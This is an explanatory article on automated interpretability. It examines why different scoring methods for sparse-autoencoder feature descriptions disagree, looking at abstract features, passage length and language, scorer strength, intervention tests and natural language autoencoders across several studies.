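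More generally, if a feature fires on one token out of $n$, and the scorer predicts equal activation on $k$ tokens that include the right one, then

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{n-k}{k\,(n-1)}}$$

In a 32-token passage, a score of 0.29 corresponds to a $k$ of about 9. A scorer that always found the right quarter of the passage but couldn't narrow it down further would therefore get about the median score that Paulo and colleagues found for Gemma 2 9B. Real errors are less regular, and some lower the score more. If the four predicted tokens in the example had just missed the active one, the correlation would have been −0.38.

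A feature can also stay active for longer than its description suggests. The code-error feature that Templeton and colleagues examined fires almost continuously after the misspelled variable "rihgt" appears. "Errors in code" describes the feature well, but most readers would expect it to fire only on the misspelled name. If it were inactive on the first 20 tokens of a 40-token passage and equally active on the last 20, and the scorer predicted activity only on the 21st token, the score would be 0.16.

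### Four features whose scores disagree

Paulo and colleagues discuss four features of Gemma 2 9B that do well on one score and badly on another. Only those in layers 16 and 24 are from the central third of the model's 42 layers.

| Feature | Description, shortened | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 281, layer 8 | URLs that contain query parameters | fuzzing 0.97 | simulation 0.19 |
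| 2, layer 8 | verbs that link a subject to additional information | fuzzing 0.90 | detection 0.43 |
| 10, layer 16 | words that connect clauses or indicate movement or progression | embedding 0.74 | simulation 0.04 |
| 8, layer 24 | logical operators and conjunctions | simulation 0.73 | embedding 0.43 |

Feature 10 seems to be an example of this. In a passage about people waiting for someone to speak, the scorer predicted activity on "waited" and on the "to" before "speak", but the feature had fired earlier, at "to close down". The embedding model only had to match whole passages to the description, and it did fairly well because most of the activating passages mention motion.

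But the description is also vague. Verbs, prepositions and adverbs that connect clauses or indicate progression occur in almost any sentence, and "waited" and "to" both fit. A scorer that followed the description would still pick the wrong words. The feature may represent the abstract meaning in the description, or a narrower pattern that the explainer missed. Rewriting the description and scoring it again could have helped distinguish these possibilities, but Paulo and colleagues don't report trying that.

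The URL feature shows that predictions can be misplaced for concrete features too. URLs are easy to recognise, and the fuzzing scorer was almost always right because the marked tokens were usually either part of a link or clearly not. In simulation, the scorer had to guess which part of the URL activated the feature, and the score fell to 0.19.

Feature 8 has a high simulation score even though its description names a function that many words can serve, which seems to count against the argument. But the active word is "plus" in all three passages that Paulo and colleagues quote, so the feature may be tied to that one word and be less abstract than its description suggests.

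Detection was the harder test for feature 2. Linking verbs appear in most passages, so knowing that the feature responds to some of them hardly helps to predict which passages activate it. Detection works well for rare topics, but a description of a common grammatical pattern can score poorly even when it names the right kind of word.

### Abstract features can fire at exact places

The claim that an abstract concept belongs to a passage combines what makes a feature active with where in the text it fires. For example, whether the addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fires depends on what a function does, which the model may have to work out from code many tokens earlier. But the feature fires at specific places, such as the function's name where the code calls it and the end of the function's definition.

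The antonym features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are similar. A description such as "text about opposites" would give a scorer only the meaning, while "the next word should be an opposite" would also give the position. The difficulty therefore comes more from descriptions that leave out the position than from abstract concepts.

Cunningham and colleagues note that language models explaining features sometimes struggle to find patterns that depend on the previous or next token instead of the active one. In the last of Pythia-70M's six layers, the researchers found a feature that is active on tokens inside parentheses and predicts the closing parenthesis. Almost any token inside parentheses can activate it, so a list of those tokens would not reveal the pattern.

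There is some evidence that middle-layer features are less closely tied to particular words. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compares each feature's direction with the model's output vectors to see which tokens the feature promotes. A feature counts as token-aligned if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and vectors, and a few tokens dominate. About a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B are token-aligned. The share is high in the first layers, falls towards the middle and rises again near the output.

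Liu and Deng call these features "semantic", but a feature that promotes "trust", "Trust" and "distrust" is closer to the opposite of abstract. Llama 3.1 8B shows a different pattern, with the share rising from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. When Liu and Deng use the model's input vectors instead, the share starts very high and becomes negligible after the first third of the layers. They set the thresholds partly by inspection, but varying the thresholds changed the shape of the curves little.

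If features without a characteristic word were generally hard to verify, fuzzing scores in Gemma 2 9B should dip in the middle layers, because the scorer also has to judge tokens in fuzzing. Instead, the fuzzing scores stay level after the first few layers. Simulation scores could still dip, because the scorer then has to find the tokens itself, but the published scores for this model don't show whether they do.

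### Short passages, mostly in one language

An abstract feature may depend on more text than the test provides. Paulo and colleagues showed 32-token passages to the explainer. They expected to miss features that are active over longer contexts, and left those features for future work. The passages in the fuzzing runs that Chen examined were only 17 tokens long. A feature that responds to sarcasm building up over a page would be hard to recognise from passages of either length.

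Modest changes to the length of the passages had little effect on Paulo and colleagues' scores. This suggests that a slightly longer window would not help much, but it provides little evidence about features that take several paragraphs to recognize.

The language of the test text can have the opposite effect. The passages that Paulo and colleagues quote are all in English. If a feature fires equally on "bridge", "pont" and "桥", an explainer given only English passages may describe it as "the word 'bridge'". This description is wrong, but it could score almost perfectly on English test text.

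A test in several languages would expose the mistake, because the description would miss every activation outside English. Testing only in English hides the feature's language independence and inflates its score, so it can't explain why shared features would score badly.

### Better descriptions and stronger scorers

Another way to test the argument is to keep the same features but change who writes or applies the descriptions. Paulo and colleagues made both changes on Gemma 2 9B, and the table gives the median scores. The simulation scores, and all scores for descriptions written by people, cover only 100 features.

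| Description written by | Scored by | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| people | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

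With descriptions written by people, simulation scores rose, while fuzzing and detection scores stayed about the same. The median embedding score (not in the table) also rose slightly, from 0.67 with descriptions by Llama 3.1 70B to 0.71, so the gain in simulation may not come only from naming the active tokens more precisely. A stronger scorer also raised simulation scores, while detection scores fell slightly. This suggests that part of the simulation gap comes from how well the scorer locates the active token.

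The gains are small, though. In the simple model with one active token out of 32, raising the score from 0.29 to 0.36 means narrowing the guess from about nine tokens to six. Paulo and colleagues did not combine human descriptions with the stronger scorer. Even if the two gains added up, the score would be about 0.40, leaving most of the variation in the activations unexplained.

Using Claude as the scorer also raised the rank correlation between detection and simulation from 0.31 to 0.38 on 100 features, so some of the disagreement between the two tests came from scorer mistakes. Chen found a larger difference between scorers on GPT-2 small. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 on the same passages where the commercial scoring model scored 0.331. Both scored close to zero with shuffled descriptions, so both used the descriptions, but the open model used them less effectively.

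Simulation scores may depend a lot on whether the scorer has to find the tokens where a feature activates. Van der Ben and colleagues describe their simulation score as token-level, but they ask the scorer how strongly the feature would activate on "each text", without mentioning tokens. If the scorer gave one number per passage, this could help explain why their averages for Pythia-160M were about twice those that Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose reported. The two studies also used different dictionaries and scorers, which could explain the difference too.

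### Judging a description without locating tokens

In earlier work, Templeton and colleagues chose features that corresponded to definite sets of tokens, such as Arabic script, and checked how reliably those tokens appeared when the feature was active. This method doesn't work for abstract features, so they showed Claude 3 Opus a description of the feature and a passage with the text where it was active highlighted, and asked the model to rate the match from 0 to 3.

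The researchers rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Strong activations almost always fitted the description, and weaker ones fitted less well. But the researchers chose these four because their meanings were straightforward. They say that the more abstract or nuanced features in their paper are harder to assess quantitatively. The high ratings therefore don't show that the rubric works for those features.

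The rubric still depends partly on tokens. To score a 3, a feature must cleanly identify the highlighted text, while a feature that is only loosely related to that text or matches the context near it scores a 2. An antonym feature highlighted on a quotation mark could easily get a 2 even if its description were exactly right. The ratings also can't show whether a feature fires on *all* text that fits its description, because the judge is given only text on which it fired.

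*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) used a test that ignores where in a sentence a feature activates. A language model read the feature's description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The researchers recorded the feature's highest activation in each sentence, and the description passed if the average was higher for the first five.

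Descriptions based on activating passages passed for only about 57% of residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B. That is better than it may sound, because a wrong description would usually fail: most features would not activate on any of the ten sentences. The other 43% failed for reasons other than a wrongly predicted token. The description may have been wrong or too broad, or the generated sentences may have missed a narrower concept. This is good evidence that token placement is not the only problem.

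When the explainer also saw a list of the tokens that the feature promotes in the model's output, the pass rate rose to 67%. At least some of the failures therefore occurred because the descriptions left out something important, not because the features couldn't be described.

Dropping simulation would also lose information, because detection and fuzzing mostly don't measure how strongly a feature fires. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tests this with 80 artificial features whose correct descriptions are known. For each feature, one description correctly states which inputs activate it strongly and which moderately, and another swaps the two. A scorer that predicted activation strength in steps rated the correct description higher for 67 features, and the study's own method did so for all 80. Yes-or-no and fuzzing-style scorers did so for at most 22, because both descriptions name the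 same active inputs.

### Testing what a feature does

A researcher can check whether activating a feature has the effect that its description suggests, instead of predicting where the feature fires. For their intervention scores, Paulo and colleagues cut each prompt at the first token that activated the feature and generated up to eight more tokens from Gemma 2 9B with the feature amplified. The descriptions came from separate prompts and were based on the tokens whose probability rose most.

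Random directions had no easily described effects, even late in the network, so the method detects something specific to the SAE's features. But since the scores rise with depth, the method suits late layers better than middle ones. A middle-layer feature affects the output through many further layers, and eight tokens may not be enough for its effect to show.

A list of promoted tokens can also make an abstract feature look incoherent. An antonym feature might promote "large" after "small", "cold" after "hot", and Chinese words in a Chinese prompt. To identify the feature, an explainer would have to connect each promoted word to its opposite in the prompt. Intervention scoring doesn't require finding the active token, but it can still miss an abstract rule that produces different words in different contexts.

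Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input-based and output-based feature descriptions more broadly. In their output test, a judge received a description and three sets of generated text, one of them written with the described feature amplified, and had to pick that set. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. For the same features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge picked correctly 49% of the time with descriptions based on activating passages and 57% of the time with descriptions based on the tokens closest to the feature's direction.

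They also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features, using descriptions that passed both tests. In 41% of cases the descriptions were similar, and in 23% the output-based one was more general. In another 23%, the two described different parts of one function. One such feature is active in text about business competition and promotes words about war, which together suggest expressions like "trade war" and "bidding war". Descriptions based on activating passages can thus be too narrow or incomplete, which would lower scores even on a fair test. The sample covered many layers, so it doesn't show that this is more common in the middle layers.

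High simulation scores don't reliably indicate a feature's role either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. Only 64% of the test sentences that fitted a description activated the neuron, and the descriptions covered only half of the sentences that activated the neurons. Among these neurons, simulation scores were almost uncorrelated with accuracy on this test (correlation of −0.1).

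The paper explains how a wrong description can score perfectly. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error lowers the score only if "2001" appears in the test passages. If "2001" occurs in one passage in a thousand, five random passages have about a 0.5% chance of including it. Simulation can therefore miss a mistake about rare text. It can also give a low score to a correct description that is vague about where in the text the neuron fires.

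The causal test copied neuron activations from one prompt into another. For example, if certain neurons represent the year, copying their values from a prompt about 2000 into one about 2023 should make the model answer 2001 when asked for the following year. Neurons chosen by their descriptions did about as well as random ones, except for those related to numbers. Neurons chosen by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words did much better. So neurons with the expected effects existed, but the descriptions were a poor way to find them.

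Vague wording contributes to the problem. More than 30% of the descriptions contained the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" covers cheese, or Italian food in general. The paper suggests writing descriptions in a programming language to make them more precise. That might work for years and spellings, but it is hard to see how it would help with sarcasm.

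### New explainers in 2026

Some newer methods describe a feature without relying on passages that activate it. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) add a feature's direction to a language model's residual stream and train the later layers to describe the feature. They check whether the new description agrees with the existing one on Neuronpedia.

In the 62-layer Gemma 3 27B, agreement was 48% at layer 16, 39% at layer 31, 40% at layer 40 and 25% at layer 53, with the same amount of training data at each layer. Agreement was not unusually low in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues suggest that it falls with depth because fewer layers remain to process the added direction, though each layer also had its own SAE. They tested only features whose passages a language model judged to share a clear pattern, which may have excluded the hardest abstract ones. Agreement with an existing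 description also doesn't show that either description is correct.

Some disagreements suggest that standard descriptions can be too abstract. For one feature in layer 16, the most active token was always "forever". Neuronpedia's description was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the new method's was "forever". A scorer using the Neuronpedia description would probably also predict activity on "permanent" and "eternal", which would lower the score because the feature is tied to a single word. A low simulation score with an abstract description therefore doesn't show that the feature itself is abstract.

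Natural language autoencoders describe a whole activation vector instead of a single feature. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one model to write the description and another to reconstruct the vector from the text alone. In middle-to-late layers of three Claude models, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance. Before this joint training, models trained only on summaries of the preceding text typically reached 30% to 40%. Language can therefore convey much of what these layers represent when the test doesn't involve predicting activations token by token. But the descriptions are several paragraphs long for a single token position, so the result doesn't show that a short sentence can describe one feature.

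The method can also recover properties that don't belong to any particular word. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to layer 24 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, using English essays by native speakers of nine languages. Qwen3-8B had to identify the writer's native language, either from the essay itself or from descriptions of four to eight of its activations. Across 32 ways of asking this and similar questions, the model was almost always more accurate with the descriptions than with the essay.

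A description can contain false statements and still produce a good reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often get the theme right but invent details, such as naming a particular king when the text mentions only a dynasty. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a description can be specific enough to identify an activation without explaining it. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that two descriptions can fit different sets of possible activations but get the same reconstruction score if the sets have the same average. They instead train the describing model on how likely the real activation is given the description. In Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, this kept the descriptions as useful as before, and invented details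 increased more slowly during training.
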